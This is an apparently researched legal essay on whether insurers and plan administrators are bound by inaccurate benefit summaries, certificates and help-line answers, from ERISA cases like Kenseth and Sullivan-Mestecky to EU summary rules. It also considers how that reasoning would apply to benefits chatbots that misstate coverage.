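The 2010 decision left open whether ERISA offered Kenseth any remedy. In 2011 the trial judge concluded that it did not and ruled for Dean again. She remarked that many people might be surprised that Dean had "no legal duty to make things right". The Supreme Court then decided Amara.

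In *Deborah Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan, Incorporated*, Rovner (2013) held that Kenseth could seek money to make her whole, most likely through surcharge, if she proved that Dean had breached its duty and that the breach had caused her loss. The court sent both questions back to the trial judge.

Dean argued that its answer had not harmed Kenseth because she would have had the operation anyway. Kenseth testified that she "probably wouldn't have had the surgery if it wasn't covered". Her surgeon said she could have continued her existing treatments and had the operation later. Her husband's insurance also excluded complications, though Rovner thought its wording was open to argument too.

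Kenseth could also show a loss by proving that she would have negotiated a lower price. Under its contracts with the hospital and doctors, Dean would have paid about $35,000 for the care that cost her $77,974. Rovner was confident that a patient who could still decline the operation could have negotiated a price in between. Kenseth's reliance loss would be $27,974 if she had got the bill down to $50,000, for example, and zero if she would have paid the full price regardless. If she would have put the operation off indefinitely, the loss could approach the whole bill, less whatever she would have spent on other treatment.

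All of this is hard to prove after an irreversible operation. Rovner partly blamed Dean for that difficulty, because Dean's assurance that it would pay had led Kenseth to stop looking for alternatives.

Judge Daniel Manion agreed that the case needed a trial but wrote separately to warn that not every payment a plaintiff might want counts as surcharge. The remedy is now less secure than it looked in 2013, because Rovner drew support from a 2012 Fourth Circuit decision and the Fourth Circuit has since rejected surcharge. A caller with the same facts in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit, would have a serious problem, because surcharge would be unavailable and Kenseth had already lost on estoppel.

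### A yearly salary entered as a weekly one

Kathleen Sullivan worked for the New York Telephone Company, a predecessor of Verizon, from 1970 to 1978 and earned $18,600 a year. Verizon ended her benefits when her husband, another former employee, died in 2005, and she spent years disputing the decision. In June 2011 she contacted the Verizon Benefits Center, which the contractor Aon Hewitt ran for Verizon. The centre sent her a worksheet on Verizon letterhead that offered her $679,700 of life insurance, described as "1 x Pay".

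Aon Hewitt had entered her yearly salary as her weekly salary, so its records showed an annual income of $970,920 ($18,600 multiplied by 52.2). The plan provided a percentage of annual salary, with lower percentages at older ages, and $679,700 is about 70 per cent of the inflated salary.

Later communications repeated the number. Sullivan received confirmations of her enrolment, cover and beneficiary, and a tax form that treated the insurance as income. She was surprised and kept calling. In December 2011 she told a representative that she had benefits she "didn't even know existed", and the representative confirmed the amount four times in that conversation.

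In July, an Aon Hewitt employee had already written to a colleague that the amount seemed high and asked whether the software could be wrong. The colleague replied the next day that Sullivan's income had been $970,920 and that the insurance was correct. The colleague had apparently checked the insurance amount against an income figure in the system that came from the same mistake.

Sullivan died in November 2012. Her daughter, Kristine Sullivan-Mestecky, had housed her rent-free, paid her living costs and debts, and taken unpaid leave to care for her. Sullivan-Mestecky claimed $582,600, the promised sum after the reduction for age. Prudential, which handled claims under the policy, paid $11,400, nearly all of it for the funeral.

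In *Sullivan-Mestecky v. Verizon* (2020), the Second Circuit rejected the daughter's claim against Verizon and Prudential for benefits under the plan. The plan based the insurance on annual salary and gave both companies discretion to interpret its terms. It also incorporated "enrollment materials", which arguably included the worksheet, but it was still reasonable for the companies to follow the salary clause.

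Her claim for equitable relief against Verizon survived, and the appeals court thought her allegations could support estoppel, surcharge or reformation. The Second Circuit requires "extraordinary circumstances" for estoppel in an ERISA case, and the trial judge had looked for a deliberate attempt to influence Sullivan's conduct. The appeals court decided that gross negligence could be enough. It pointed to the size of the error, the repeated assurances and the failure to investigate after both Sullivan and an Aon Hewitt employee had questioned the figure. The telephone assurances could not change the plan by themselves, but they counted as part of the circumstances.

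The court went further on reformation than it had in Amara, where CIGNA had deliberately deceived its staff. It accepted that Verizon's misstatements could amount to fraud in the broader sense equity courts use, which does not require intent to deceive.

The court was generous on surcharge. It reasoned that Sullivan had lost the chance to buy other life insurance and allowed her daughter to seek the amount of the promised policy. But few people late in life could buy more than half a million dollars of coverage, and the premiums would have been high. The rent, debts and lost wages are probably closer to what the wrong answer cost the family.

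Both claims against Prudential failed. It had sent Sullivan one letter, about how her insurance would decrease as she aged, and the court found that it had no duty to check Verizon's work. The case against Verizon went back to the trial court, where the daughter still had to prove her allegations.

### When a clerical answer becomes the fiduciary's responsibility

In a 1975 bulletin, the Department of Labor listed tasks that do not make a person a fiduciary if the person only applies rules made by others. The list includes calculating benefits, processing claims and advising members of their rights and options. For example, an employee who calculates pensions from a formula is doing clerical work, but one who has the final say in eligibility disputes is a fiduciary. A plan's administrator is always a fiduciary because of the position. The administrator may rely on information from clerical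 workers if it chose them prudently and has no reason to doubt their competence.

Courts apply the distinction strictly to individual employees. In *Tocker v. Kraft Foods North America, Inc. Retirement Plan* (2012), the Second Circuit held that an employee who determined a member's eligibility was not necessarily acting as a fiduciary, because applying eligibility rules is clerical work.

The harder issue is whether the employee's clerical status also protects the administrator. In *In re DeRogatis* (2018), the trial judge ruled that it did, and the Second Circuit disagreed. The pension fund in the case still won, but the health fund had to answer the claim because its SPD was unclear and there was evidence that its agents had misstated the benefits.

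Two years later, Verizon made the same argument about Aon Hewitt, and it failed. The Second Circuit reasoned that an administrator acts as a fiduciary when it communicates with members about their benefits, even if it does so through clerical agents. The court therefore attributed Aon Hewitt's gross negligence to Verizon.

The Seventh Circuit refuses to attribute an employee's mistake to the fiduciary in this way and asks what the fiduciary itself did wrong. The results will often be the same, since an administrator with obscure documents and untrained staff could be liable under either approach. They could differ where the documents are clear and the staff were well trained, because the Seventh Circuit would then excuse the administrator. The Second Circuit has left open whether a clear SPD protects an administrator when the member had no reason to know what was in it.

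### What carries over to a benefits chatbot

A benefits chatbot does much the same job as Detmer. Members ask about their own operation or pension and may leave out the decisive fact because they do not know it matters. Rovner discussed an earlier case, Eddy (1990). The trial judge in that case had found that a man facing surgery asked his insurer whether he could "continue" his group cover, when his right was to "convert" it to an individual policy. The appeals court held that the insurer still had to explain his options, observing that his ignorance "often limits the ability to ask precisely the right questions". A chatbot could ask everyone who mentions surgery whether it follows from an earlier operation. Rovner thought a prudent insurer might train its staff to raise such points, but did not decide whether Dean had to.

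Like Detmer, a chatbot has no authority to change the plan. If courts treated its answers as clerical work, the Seventh Circuit's approach would have them examine how clear the administrator's documents were, how it tested and supervised the chatbot, and whether it told members where to get a binding decision. The Department of Labor's standard for relying on clerical workers would be hard to meet, because an administrator who knows that a chatbot sometimes gets terms wrong has reason to doubt its competence from the start.

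Asking again may not expose a wrong answer from a help line or a chatbot. Sullivan asked again, as a careful person should, but every representative was apparently working from the same bad record. A member who asks a chatbot the same question twice is likewise consulting the same system and documents.

The Seventh Circuit excuses a careful fiduciary for an employee's occasional mistake because some mistakes are inevitable in any organisation. That reasoning fits a chatbot less well. A chatbot also makes isolated mistakes, but if it misreads an exclusion whenever members ask about complications, the error is more like a misprint in a booklet than one employee's mistake on a call.

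Evidence of what a member was told should be easier to find for an AI chat than it was for Kenseth's phone call. Nobody recorded the call, Dean destroyed handwritten notes after 30 days, and Detmer could not remember the conversation. A deployer can keep every chat, and the member can save a copy.

On the other hand, a person at Aon Hewitt noticed that Sullivan's figure looked wrong, and the finding of gross negligence rested partly on the missed chance to correct it. If no employee reads the chats, nobody may notice a member's surprise unless the deployer has built the system to flag it. A court might find the lack of monitoring itself negligent, but neither case decides that question.

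The biggest difference may be the relationship between the parties. Rovner emphasised that Dean and Kenseth were not dealing at arm's length. Dean had duties to warn Kenseth and show her how to get a binding answer because it was a fiduciary. ERISA does not impose those duties on a home insurer or an airline, so a customer misled by either company's chatbot needs different legal grounds.

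## Insurance certificates that differ from the policy

State insurance law gives some customers a more direct claim than ERISA gave Kenseth or CIGNA's employees. When an employer or association buys group insurance, it makes one contract with the insurer, called the master policy, and each member receives a certificate that summarises the cover. Courts in several states enforce the certificate when it describes broader cover than the master policy. The member claims under the insurance contract, so they don't have to prove that the insurer breached a duty or that the wrong text caused a loss.

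Insurers and their agents send certificates to outsiders, such as a property owner who wants proof that a builder has liability insurance. These certificates usually state that they confer no rights, and courts usually enforce that statement.

### Certificates for members of a group

Sherri Fittro, a grocery clerk in Longview, Washington, had health insurance through her job under a group policy from Lincoln National. In September 1981 a car accident left her quadriplegic. Lincoln had given her a certificate, as state law required, but it did not distribute the master policy, though members could look at a copy in its local office.

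Under the master policy, a totally disabled employee's medical cover continued for at most 12 months after her insurance ended. Lincoln calculated that cover ended on September 30, 1983, after two years made up of two months already paid for, four months without premiums, six months at Fittro's own expense and the 12-month extension.

The certificate summarized the extension in one sentence, which said a disabled person would keep receiving benefits "providing he remains totally disabled for a period of 12 months following termination". Lincoln presumably meant that benefits would last for up to 12 months. Fittro argued that 12 months of disability was only the qualifying condition, and that benefits then continued up to the policy's limit of $250,000.

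Lincoln had paid $45,920 when it stopped payments in November 1982 because Fittro had taken a full-time job at a credit union, where she typed one key at a time with a pencil strapped to her hand. The trial court found that she was still totally disabled, and Lincoln failed to challenge that finding in time.

In *Fittro v. Lincoln National Life Ins. Co.* (1988), the Washington Supreme Court read the certificate as an average person would and concluded that it covered Fittro for as long as her disability lasted. The court did not explain why an average person would prefer her reading to Lincoln's. The sentence can be read either way, but Lincoln wrote it.

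A state statute requires insurers to supply a certificate that states the "essential features" of the cover. The court reasoned that only an accurate certificate serves the statute's purpose, because people who do not know that their cover is inadequate cannot buy more. It therefore treated the certificate as part of the contract, alongside the master policy, and applied the broader cover where the two conflicted.

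Lincoln had printed a disclaimer on the certificate's cover saying that the certificate did "not amend, extend or alter" the policy. The next paragraph read, "The benefits are as described in this certificate booklet." The court refused to enforce the disclaimer where the law requires the certificate and the member is unlikely to see any other document before running up medical bills. Otherwise, every member would have to obtain the policy and check the certificate against it for discrepancies about a claim that had not yet arisen. The court considered that too great a burden, in effect refusing to apply the duty to read to the master policy.

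The Supreme Court later reached the opposite result for SPDs in Amara, although ERISA requires those too. (ERISA also displaces some state law on private employers' plans.)

The Washington court drew on an older California case about a life insurance certificate. Edgar Humphrey worked for Pacific Gas and Electric, had $14,000 of group life insurance and paid part of the premium. His certificate reduced the insurance to $1,000 on retirement, but it also continued the insurance for up to a year if an employee stopped work because of disability. Humphrey stopped working in July 1962 because of severe emphysema, used up his paid leave in December and retired on July 1, 1963. He died eight weeks later, and the insurer, Equitable, paid his widow $1,000.

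In *Humphrey v. Equitable Life Assur. Soc.*, Justice Mosk (1967) read the retirement and disability clauses as independent, so retiring did not shorten the year of full cover. He assumed that the master policy would still have reduced the insurance, but he enforced the certificate. Equitable pointed out that the certificate was expressly "subject to" the master policy, and that a California statute defined the whole contract as the policy and the applications for it. Mosk replied that another section of the same code required certificates, and that an incorrect description could not satisfy it. The widow won the remaining $13,000, less any premiums her husband would have owed since December.

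Humphrey's employer wrote to him in June to warn him about the reduction, and three officials brought the $1,000 policy to his home. Equitable argued that he knew what he was getting, but the court held that he had not given up his rights by accepting the smaller policy.

Mosk borrowed much of his reasoning from *Riske v. National Casualty*, a 1954 Wisconsin case. The master policy covered the medical costs of an employee's "wife", while the certificate covered those of a "spouse", and the person who needed treatment was an employee's husband. The court enforced the certificate, writing that insurers would "merely set a trap for the insured" if they could misstate the cover in a certificate as long as they referred members to the policy.

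An insurer can also lose part of an exclusion by leaving it out of the certificate. Bobby Wayne Martin died in Oklahoma of a self-inflicted gunshot wound, and the trial court found he had not intended to kill himself. The master policy excluded suicide and "any self-inflicted injury", but his certificate excluded only suicide and, in a garbled phrase, "any attempt threat". In *Martin v. Oklahoma Farmers Union*, Chief Justice Irwin (1981) applied the certificate's narrower exclusion, so the insurer had to pay. He noted that the certificate had offered broader coverage than the policy in all the earlier cases, and he limited the ruling to such certificates.

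A member may not even need to have read the certificate. John Lee, a 39-year employee of a Tennessee printing company, received a certificate for $100,000 of accident insurance and put it in his lock box without knowing what it covered. The certificate included total disability, but the master policy, kept at the parent company's headquarters in California, did not. A car accident later left Lee permanently disabled. After he made a claim, the insurer discovered that it had made the same mistake in every certificate under the policy.

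In *Life Insurance Co. of North America v. John A. Lee* (1975), Judge Cecil enforced the certificate for the Sixth Circuit even though Lee had paid $7.25 a month, 50 cents less than the price with disability cover. Under Tennessee law, an employee who contributes to the premium has a contract with the insurer, and the certificate is part of that contract.

These courts awarded the promised benefit, which may be much more than what the employee lost by relying on the certificate. Lee could hardly have passed up other disability insurance because of a certificate he had not read. The Washington court's argument about buying more cover therefore does not apply to him, though it would apply to a colleague who had read the certificate carefully. In *Fittro*, one judge on the lower appeals court had rejected estoppel because nothing showed that Fittro had relied on the certificate's wording. The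 Supreme Court avoided the problem by making the certificate part of the contract.

The rule is still defensible because, under the alternative, someone in Fittro's position would have to prove after the accident what extra insurance she would have bought before it.

### The Arkansas approach and Washington's regulation

An Arkansas case with a confusingly similar name had the opposite result. James Humphreys died at work when a hydraulic drill press exploded. His employer, the Holland Company, had bought group insurance that covered accidental deaths only outside work. The insurer said that Holland's workers' compensation insurance already covered deaths on the job and that the narrower cover was much cheaper.

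Humphreys's certificate listed a $7,000 accidental death benefit. It excluded deaths connected with work if the schedule of benefits limited coverage to accidents outside work. Holland had chosen that limit in its application, which the insurer attached to the master policy, but the certificate did not mention it. Someone with only the certificate could reasonably conclude that the exclusion did not apply.

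Justice Brown (1975), in *The Standard of America Life Insurance Company v. Mrs. Vanelane Humphreys*, ruled against the widow. He reasoned that the certificate was "merely evidence" of the insurance, was expressly subject to the master policy, and mentioned a possible limit. He also cited an earlier Arkansas ruling that an employer acts as its employees' agent in arranging group insurance. On that theory, the law treats employees as knowing whatever the employer knows about the policy.

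The theory has some basis here because Holland itself had chosen the limit. The insurer in *Lee* made a similar argument and lost because nothing showed that the employer knew the certificates were wrong. But employees do not ask their employer to read the policy for them, and Holland's knowledge did not help Humphreys unless Holland passed it on.

Brown based the decision on "the great weight of authority". Eight years earlier, Mosk had found that the weight of authority favoured the certificate. The two judges cited different volumes of the same treatise. The Washington court surveyed the question in 1988 and acknowledged a split, but concluded that most courts enforced the certificate.

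Washington has since adopted a version of the rule by regulation for long-term care insurance, which pays for help such as nursing home care. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 284-83-350* (2008), if the master policy and a certificate describe the terms differently, "the description most favorable to the insured" governs. *WAC 284-83-005* limits the chapter to long-term care policies issued from 2009 onwards. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner, in *WSR 26-05-001* (2026), amended three other sections of the chapter but not *WAC 284-83-350*.

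The regulation settles two points that the cases left open. The better description applies whether it is in the certificate or the policy, so a certificate that understates the cover does not reduce it. Irwin set that situation aside in *Martin*. The regulation also requires the insurer to apply the better description itself, so a member should not have to sue first. An insurer gains nothing from a discrepancy and may lose from one, so it has good reason to check that the texts match.

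### Certificates for third parties

A business that hires a contractor often requires the contractor to carry liability insurance and to add the business to the policy as an "additional insured", meaning the policy protects the business even though the contractor bought it. The contractor's insurance broker or agent then sends a certificate on a standard form from ACORD, an industry standards body. According to a notice in capital letters on the form, the certificate is for information only, "confers no rights upon the certificate holder" and does not "amend, extend or alter the coverage".

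Courts usually enforce that notice. The recipient has typically paid the insurer nothing and has no contract with it that the certificate could become part of. The recipient can still argue estoppel, but that requires reasonable reliance, and many courts think it unreasonable to rely on a document that warns against doing so. *This Certificate Does Not Amend, Extend or Alter the Coverage Afforded*, a 2016 survey of the cases by the insurance lawyer Kyle Heisner, identifies another obstacle. An independent broker normally acts for the customer buying insurance, even though the insurer pays the broker's commission. If the broker makes a mistake, the insurer can reply that it never made the statement.

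Two of the cases Heisner describes involved exclusions missing from a certificate. In one, the City of Alton hired a company to put on a Fourth of July fireworks display and became an additional insured under the company's policy. The policy excluded injuries to the workers who set off the fireworks. An explosion on a barge killed three of those workers and injured a fourth. The city said it had relied on the certificate and never read the policy, and it lost in the Seventh Circuit in 2000.

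In the other case, the insurer itself had issued a certificate naming the rental company Hertz as an additional insured for trucks leased to the *New York Post*. The policy excluded accidents caused by faulty workmanship on the vehicles, but the certificate did not mention this exclusion. The trial court ruled for Hertz, but the Second Circuit reversed in 1984.

The disclaimer makes sense in cases like these because a short form cannot list every exclusion, and the notice warns the recipient that the policy contains more. The recipient is usually a business that can ask for the policy before work starts, but obtaining and checking it is not always easy. Heisner notes that many insurers may refuse to release a customer's policy for privacy reasons, and that a general contractor may have numerous subcontractors' policies to check. He advises asking the policyholder, who is entitled to a copy.

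Courts also enforce the notice when the certificate is the only evidence that someone has cover. In February 2026 a New York appeals court dismissed the claim of a plaintiff whose only evidence that she was an additional insured was a certificate, as Freeman (2026) reports in *Plaintiff Alleged She Was Covered as an Additional Insured Under the Policy*. The court said that a certificate is evidence that an insurer intends to provide cover, but is not a contract to provide it.

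A disclaimer saying that a certificate does not alter the policy can work against the insurer. IRMI's *Sometimes Certificate Disclaimers Help* describes a 1995 Illinois case in which a subcontractor's policy covered a general contractor even for the general contractor's own negligence. A note typed on the certificate said the policy covered only the subcontractor's negligence. The insurer tried to rely on the note, but the court held that the certificate could not narrow the coverage because it could not alter the policy.

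A minority of courts have allowed estoppel despite the notice. West Virginia's highest court held in 2002 that an insurer may have to honour a certificate if the recipient reasonably relied on a misstatement in it. In a 1992 North Dakota case, the insurer was liable to a customer who had trusted an independent agent's certificate in good faith. The agent had to reimburse the insurer because it had not kept the insurer informed.

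### T-Mobile v. Selective

The most detailed challenge to the standard disclaimer came from a mistake about two companies with similar names. T-Mobile Northeast hired Innovative Engineering to work on a rooftop phone tower in New York City. The contract required Innovative to add T-Mobile Northeast to its liability insurance. Innovative's policy, from Selective Insurance, automatically covered anyone Innovative had agreed in writing to add, so it covered T-Mobile Northeast but not its parent company, T-Mobile USA, which had no contract with Innovative.

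For about seven years, Selective's agent, the Van Dyk Group, nevertheless sent certificates to "T-Mobile USA Inc., its Subsidiaries and Affiliates" that described those companies as additional insureds. Van Dyk signed as Selective's "Authorized Representative", and Selective never objected. In 2013 the owner of the building sued T-Mobile USA over damage from the tower. Selective refused to defend T-Mobile USA, which paid for its own defence and sued Selective in Washington, where T-Mobile USA is based.

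The case reached the Ninth Circuit, which in *T-Mobile USA Inc. v. Selective Ins. Co. of America* (2018) identified two conflicting rules of Washington law. One rule is that a certificate cannot change a policy. The other binds an insurer to statements its agent makes with actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the insurer has told the agent it may do, and apparent authority covers what the insurer's conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe the agent may do.

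Selective argued that its agreement with Van Dyk authorised only certificates that matched the policy. The Ninth Circuit replied that a private restriction does not protect an insurer against outsiders who do not know about it, and held that Van Dyk had at least apparent authority. It then asked the Washington Supreme Court which of the two rules prevailed.

In *T-Mobile USA Inc. v. Selective Insurance Company of America*, Justice Sheryl Gordon McCloud (2019) concluded that Selective was bound by its agent's certificate. An agent's authorised statement counts as the insurer's, whether it appears in a letter, an email or a certificate. Selective objected that T-Mobile USA could not reasonably have relied on the certificate, because T-Mobile USA had approved the contract between Innovative and T-Mobile Northeast and knew that it was not a party. Gordon McCloud thought the finding of apparent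 authority had already settled this, since apparent authority exists only if the outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority.

That step is open to doubt because T-Mobile USA could reasonably believe that Van Dyk had authority to issue certificates and still have reason to suspect that this one was wrong.

Gordon McCloud found that the disclaimer contradicted the statement that T-Mobile USA was an additional insured, because it said that nothing in the certificate changed the policy, which did not cover T-Mobile USA. She applied the ordinary rule that specific language in a contract or statute prevails over general language. Van Dyk had typed in the statement about T-Mobile USA, whereas the disclaimer was preprinted and applied to virtually everything on the form. She reasoned that if the disclaimer prevailed, the recipient would learn nothing from the certificate, and she repeated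 the Wisconsin court's phrase about setting a trap.

This argument also has a weakness, because part of the preprinted text was quite specific. It said that if the recipient was an additional insured, the policy itself "must be endorsed", meaning formally amended, and that a statement on the certificate was not enough. Van Dyk made exactly the mistake this text warned against. Gordon McCloud did limit the ruling. Other disclaimers may still be effective, and these failed because they "completely and absolutely" contradicted more specific promises in the same document.

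An insurers' association warned that companies might stop authorising certificates altogether. Gordon McCloud replied that insurers would have another reason to make sure their agents' statements were true, and that Selective could seek to recover its loss from Van Dyk.

Justice Madsen dissented, pointing out that most courts let the policy control. In Madsen's view, an award would be a windfall because T-Mobile USA had never contracted or paid for this coverage. Madsen accepted that estoppel might apply in other cases, but thought a company with extensive insurance experience could not reasonably rely on a form with such a plain warning.

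An earlier Washington case, *Postlewait* (1986), makes the windfall argument harder to dismiss. A company leased its cranes to a builder, received certificates stating that the builder had obtained insurance for the cranes, and then cancelled its own policy. Two arson fires damaged a crane, but the builder's insurance covered only the builder's losses. The crane owner sued the builder's insurer and lost. Gordon McCloud distinguished the case because the certificates had never described the owner as insured and had come from the builder's broker, who was not the insurer's agent. Both distinctions are sound, but the crane owner had given up its own insurance after receiving a certificate, while T-Mobile USA's only evidence of reliance was one employee's declaration.

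After the ruling, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, where Selective then argued that the policy excluded damage from architectural and engineering services. In April 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington held, in *T-Mobile USA Inc. v. Selective Insurance Company of America*, that the exclusion did not clearly apply and that Selective had therefore breached its duty to defend T-Mobile USA. The court reached this view of the exclusion partly because Selective had agreed to defend Innovative in the same lawsuit under a policy with the same exclusion. It left the amount of damages, and whether Selective had acted in bad faith, for later. The certificate had made T-Mobile USA an additional insured, but the policy's terms still determined what the insurance covered.

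### Why the results differ

In nearly all of these cases, it matters who wrote the certificate. Lincoln wrote both the certificate and the policy and could have made them agree. Selective had chosen Van Dyk and let it issue certificates for years. The builder's broker in *Postlewait* did not work for the insurer, and in 2011 a Washington appeals court refused to find cover in certificates that the policyholder's own broker had issued. An insurer can supervise its agent, but it may never see what a customer's broker sends out. But the insurers in the Arkansas and Hertz cases wrote the certificates themselves and still won.

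Courts also differ on whether they expect the reader to have seen the policy. Hardly any of the readers had. The judges in *Fittro* thought it unrealistic to expect an employee to ask for it, but the Arkansas court assumed that the employee knew its contents anyway. Courts expect more of a business that routinely receives certificates. That is reasonable for a company with a claims department, but less so for a homeowner who hires a roofer and receives the same form.

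Payment supports the group members' claims, because someone who has paid towards insurance is asking the insurer to keep its side of a bargain. Tennessee made payment part of its legal test. But courts do not require the reader to have paid the right price. Lee had paid 50 cents a month too little, and the California court deducted any unpaid premiums from the widow's award. T-Mobile USA had paid nothing and won because of Van Dyk's authority.

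The certificates' wording explains much of the remaining difference between the cases. Courts enforced the disclaimer against Alton and Hertz, whose certificates did not mention an exclusion. The disclaimer did not protect the insurer whose certificate falsely stated that T-Mobile USA "is included as an additional insured". A disclaimer is more persuasive as a warning about material omissions than as an excuse for contradicting the policy. The pattern is imperfect. Most courts would probably have enforced the disclaimer against T-Mobile USA as well, and *Martin* held an insurer to a certificate that omitted a policy term, where a statute required the certificate.

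If an insurer's chatbot told a policyholder "your policy covers this burst pipe" above a general notice that its answers may contain mistakes, the policyholder would have a good argument, under the reasoning in *T-Mobile*, that the specific statement prevails over the general disclaimer. The argument would depend on a court accepting that the insurer had authorised the chatbot to answer.

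## Laws that fix the legal force of a summary in advance

Sherri Fittro and T-Mobile USA spent years in court before they learned what legal force their certificates had. Washington's later regulation on long-term care insurance reduces that uncertainty, because insurers know in advance which description they must follow. EU and US legislators have also set rules in advance for summaries of investments, telecoms contracts and health plans. None of these laws covers home insurance, but legislators could copy their designs for it, so the burst-pipe case is still a useful test of them.

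### Liability for a misleading summary

A company that offers shares or bonds to the public in the EU normally has to publish a prospectus, a detailed account of the business, the securities and the risks. The Prospectus Regulation (2017/1129) generally requires the prospectus to include a summary. Article 7 limits the summary to 15 risk factors and seven sides of A4, with extra pages allowed in a few cases (EUR-Lex, 2026, text consolidated to June 2026). The summary must be consistent with the rest of the prospectus and may not contain cross-references to other parts of it.

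Under Article 11, nobody is liable "solely on the basis of the summary" unless the summary, when read together with the rest of the prospectus, is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or fails to provide the key information that helps people decide whether to invest.

Article 11 does not define these words, but their ordinary meaning is fairly clear. If the prospectus gives a bond's interest rate as 5 per cent and the summary gives 6, the summary is inconsistent with the prospectus. If the summary overstates last year's profit, it is inaccurate. If the prospectus repeats the wrong figure, the investor can sue over the prospectus rather than the summary. A summary that advertises the 5 per cent rate but leaves out the company's right to postpone payment may be misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

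The phrase "when read together" makes it harder to judge whether a summary omits key information. The issuer could argue that nothing is missing if page 90 of the prospectus explains the right to postpone payment, but the investor seems to have the better argument. On the issuer's reading, the condition about key information would matter only when the whole prospectus lacked it, and the investor could usually sue over the prospectus anyway. The ban on cross-references also suggests that the summary itself should contain the key information. However, the issuer can point to a compulsory warning in the summary that investors should base their decision on the prospectus as a whole.

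Member states must apply their own civil liability laws to the people responsible for the prospectus. National law therefore decides who must prove fault, whether the investor must have relied on the summary and how to calculate damages. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, has reported on the differences between national regimes, and the European Commission has to assess whether to harmonise the rules further. Article 11 does not address whether an issuer can exclude its liability by contract, so national law decides that too.

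The Regulation requires a prospectus to name the people or companies responsible for it. They must declare that, to the best of their knowledge, it matches the facts and omits nothing likely to affect its meaning. An issuer would therefore find it hard to start a dispute like the one over Van Dyk's authority to speak for Selective.

Regulation 1286/2014 gives more protection to ordinary savers who buy packaged investments, such as funds or life insurance policies whose value depends on financial markets. The firm that creates the product, which the Regulation calls the manufacturer, must produce a key information document. Under Article 11 (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated text), the manufacturer is liable for this document only if it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the binding contractual documents, or does not meet the Regulation's content requirements.

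The words "when read together" do not appear here, which weakens the argument that the full contract cures an omission. The argument is weaker still because the document must describe any insurance benefits and the circumstances that trigger them. If the document leaves out a condition for payment, the investor can argue that it breaches the Regulation, whatever the full policy says.

The investor must prove a loss that resulted from relying on the document "when making an investment". John Lee, who had not read his certificate, would get nothing under this rule. Someone who bought the product for other reasons and consulted the document only later would probably get nothing either. National law defines the loss and the damages, and the Regulation does not exclude other claims that national law may offer.

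A manufacturer cannot limit or waive these obligations by contract, so a disclaimer like the one on Fittro's certificate would not protect it. The manufacturer must also review the document regularly and revise it when necessary. But insurers owe these duties only to the policyholder. Kristine Sullivan-Mestecky, who was the beneficiary of her mother's life insurance, would have had no claim under a rule like this.

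### A summary that becomes part of the contract

EU telecoms law gives the summary more force. Before a consumer takes out a phone or internet contract, the provider must supply a short contract summary free of charge. Article 102 of Directive 2018/1972, in *Part III Services*, lists the minimum contents, which include the main features of the service, the price, the length of the contract and the conditions for renewing or ending it. If the provider cannot supply the summary in time for technical reasons, the contract takes effect only after the consumer has received the summary and confirmed agreement.

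The European Commission set a common template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2243* (2019). Norway's communications authority, Nkom, publishes a copy, *Contract Summary Template*, with fixed headings and a notice that "complete information about the service is provided in other documents". The summary still binds the provider, because Article 102(4) makes its information "an integral part of the contract", which the provider cannot alter unless both parties expressly agree. A guide on EUbusiness, a site about EU affairs, says the customer does not need to sign the summary separately. On an American insurance certificate, a notice like the one in the template would usually introduce a disclaimer.

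The customer therefore does not have to prove reliance or loss to enforce a promise in the summary. But Article 102(4) also makes the longer pre-contract information part of the contract, and it has no rule for which text prevails if they conflict. Suppose the summary gives a monthly price of €30 and the standard terms give €35. The customer can argue that the terms alter the summary without express agreement. The provider might reply that the customer agreed to the terms by signing them. That reply is weak because almost every customer signs standard terms, so accepting it would leave customers with very little protection.

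If the summary instead omits a charge that the full terms contain, both texts can apply at once, so Article 102(4) gives the customer no obvious way to escape the charge. The customer may have other arguments, for example that the provider left out something the template required. The telecoms rule is thus close to the narrower rule that the Supreme Court could have adopted in *Amara*, under which a summary binds its issuer where it contradicts the longer document. The template also removes much of the reason for Breyer's worry about defensive drafting, since a provider can't protect itself by copying the whole contract into the summary.

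Article 102 has no equivalent of Washington's rule preferring the description that favours the customer, so a provider could try to enforce a summary that promised too little.

The promise may not last for the whole contract, either. *Connecting the dots* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, criticises another of the directive's articles, which has let providers change their terms by notifying customers. French providers used it to raise subscription prices, often by €1 to €3 a month. Customers could leave instead of accepting the increase, but often could no longer find an equivalent tariff.

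A Digital Networks Act may replace Article 102. The Commission proposed the Act in January 2026, and it would repeal the directive, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act*. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state. Technology's Legal Edge's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) identifies Article 95 as the new provision on contract information. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act* (2026) describes the consumer rules as largely carried over from the directive.

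BEUC objects that uniform rules would stop countries from offering more protection. German providers, for instance, must supply a standardised product information sheet as soon as they start marketing. In a survey by the German consumer federation vzbv, 88 per cent of consumers used these sheets or considered them important. BEUC warns that the German requirement would lapse unless Article 95 allows national additions.

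Loi (2026) reported in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* that in late October the proposal was still approaching the amendment stage in a parliamentary committee. Article 102 therefore remains the current rule, and the final wording of Article 95 will determine whether the summary stays part of the contract.

### A prescribed form with fines

American health insurers and group health plans must give people a Summary of Benefits and Coverage (SBC), in addition to the SPD that ERISA requires for employer plans. The rule, in eCFR's *Summary of benefits and coverage and uniform glossary*, limits an SBC to four double-sided pages in at least 12-point type. The Department of Health and Human Services prescribes the form and its instructions. Insurers and plans must use terms the average member can understand, and a standard glossary defines terms such as "deductible" and "medically necessary".

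An SBC must describe the "exceptions, reductions, and limitations" of coverage. This requirement is meant to prevent material omissions, but the page limit makes it harder to meet. Even if a short form included the line that decided Kenseth's case, about services "related to a non-covered benefit", a patient might not realize that it applied to her.

The SBC also contains worked examples, which may help where a general description does not. The department can specify up to six common situations, such as pregnancy or a serious chronic illness, each with a sample course of treatment. The insurer simulates how it would process the claims and shows what the patient would pay after deductibles, exclusions and other limits. Readers can understand these examples without interpreting the clauses, but they get no such help with other situations.

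Every SBC must state that it is only a summary and that readers should consult the plan document or policy for the governing terms. The judges in *Fittro* refused to enforce a disclaimer that the insurer had chosen to print, but they might have found it harder to disregard one that federal law required.

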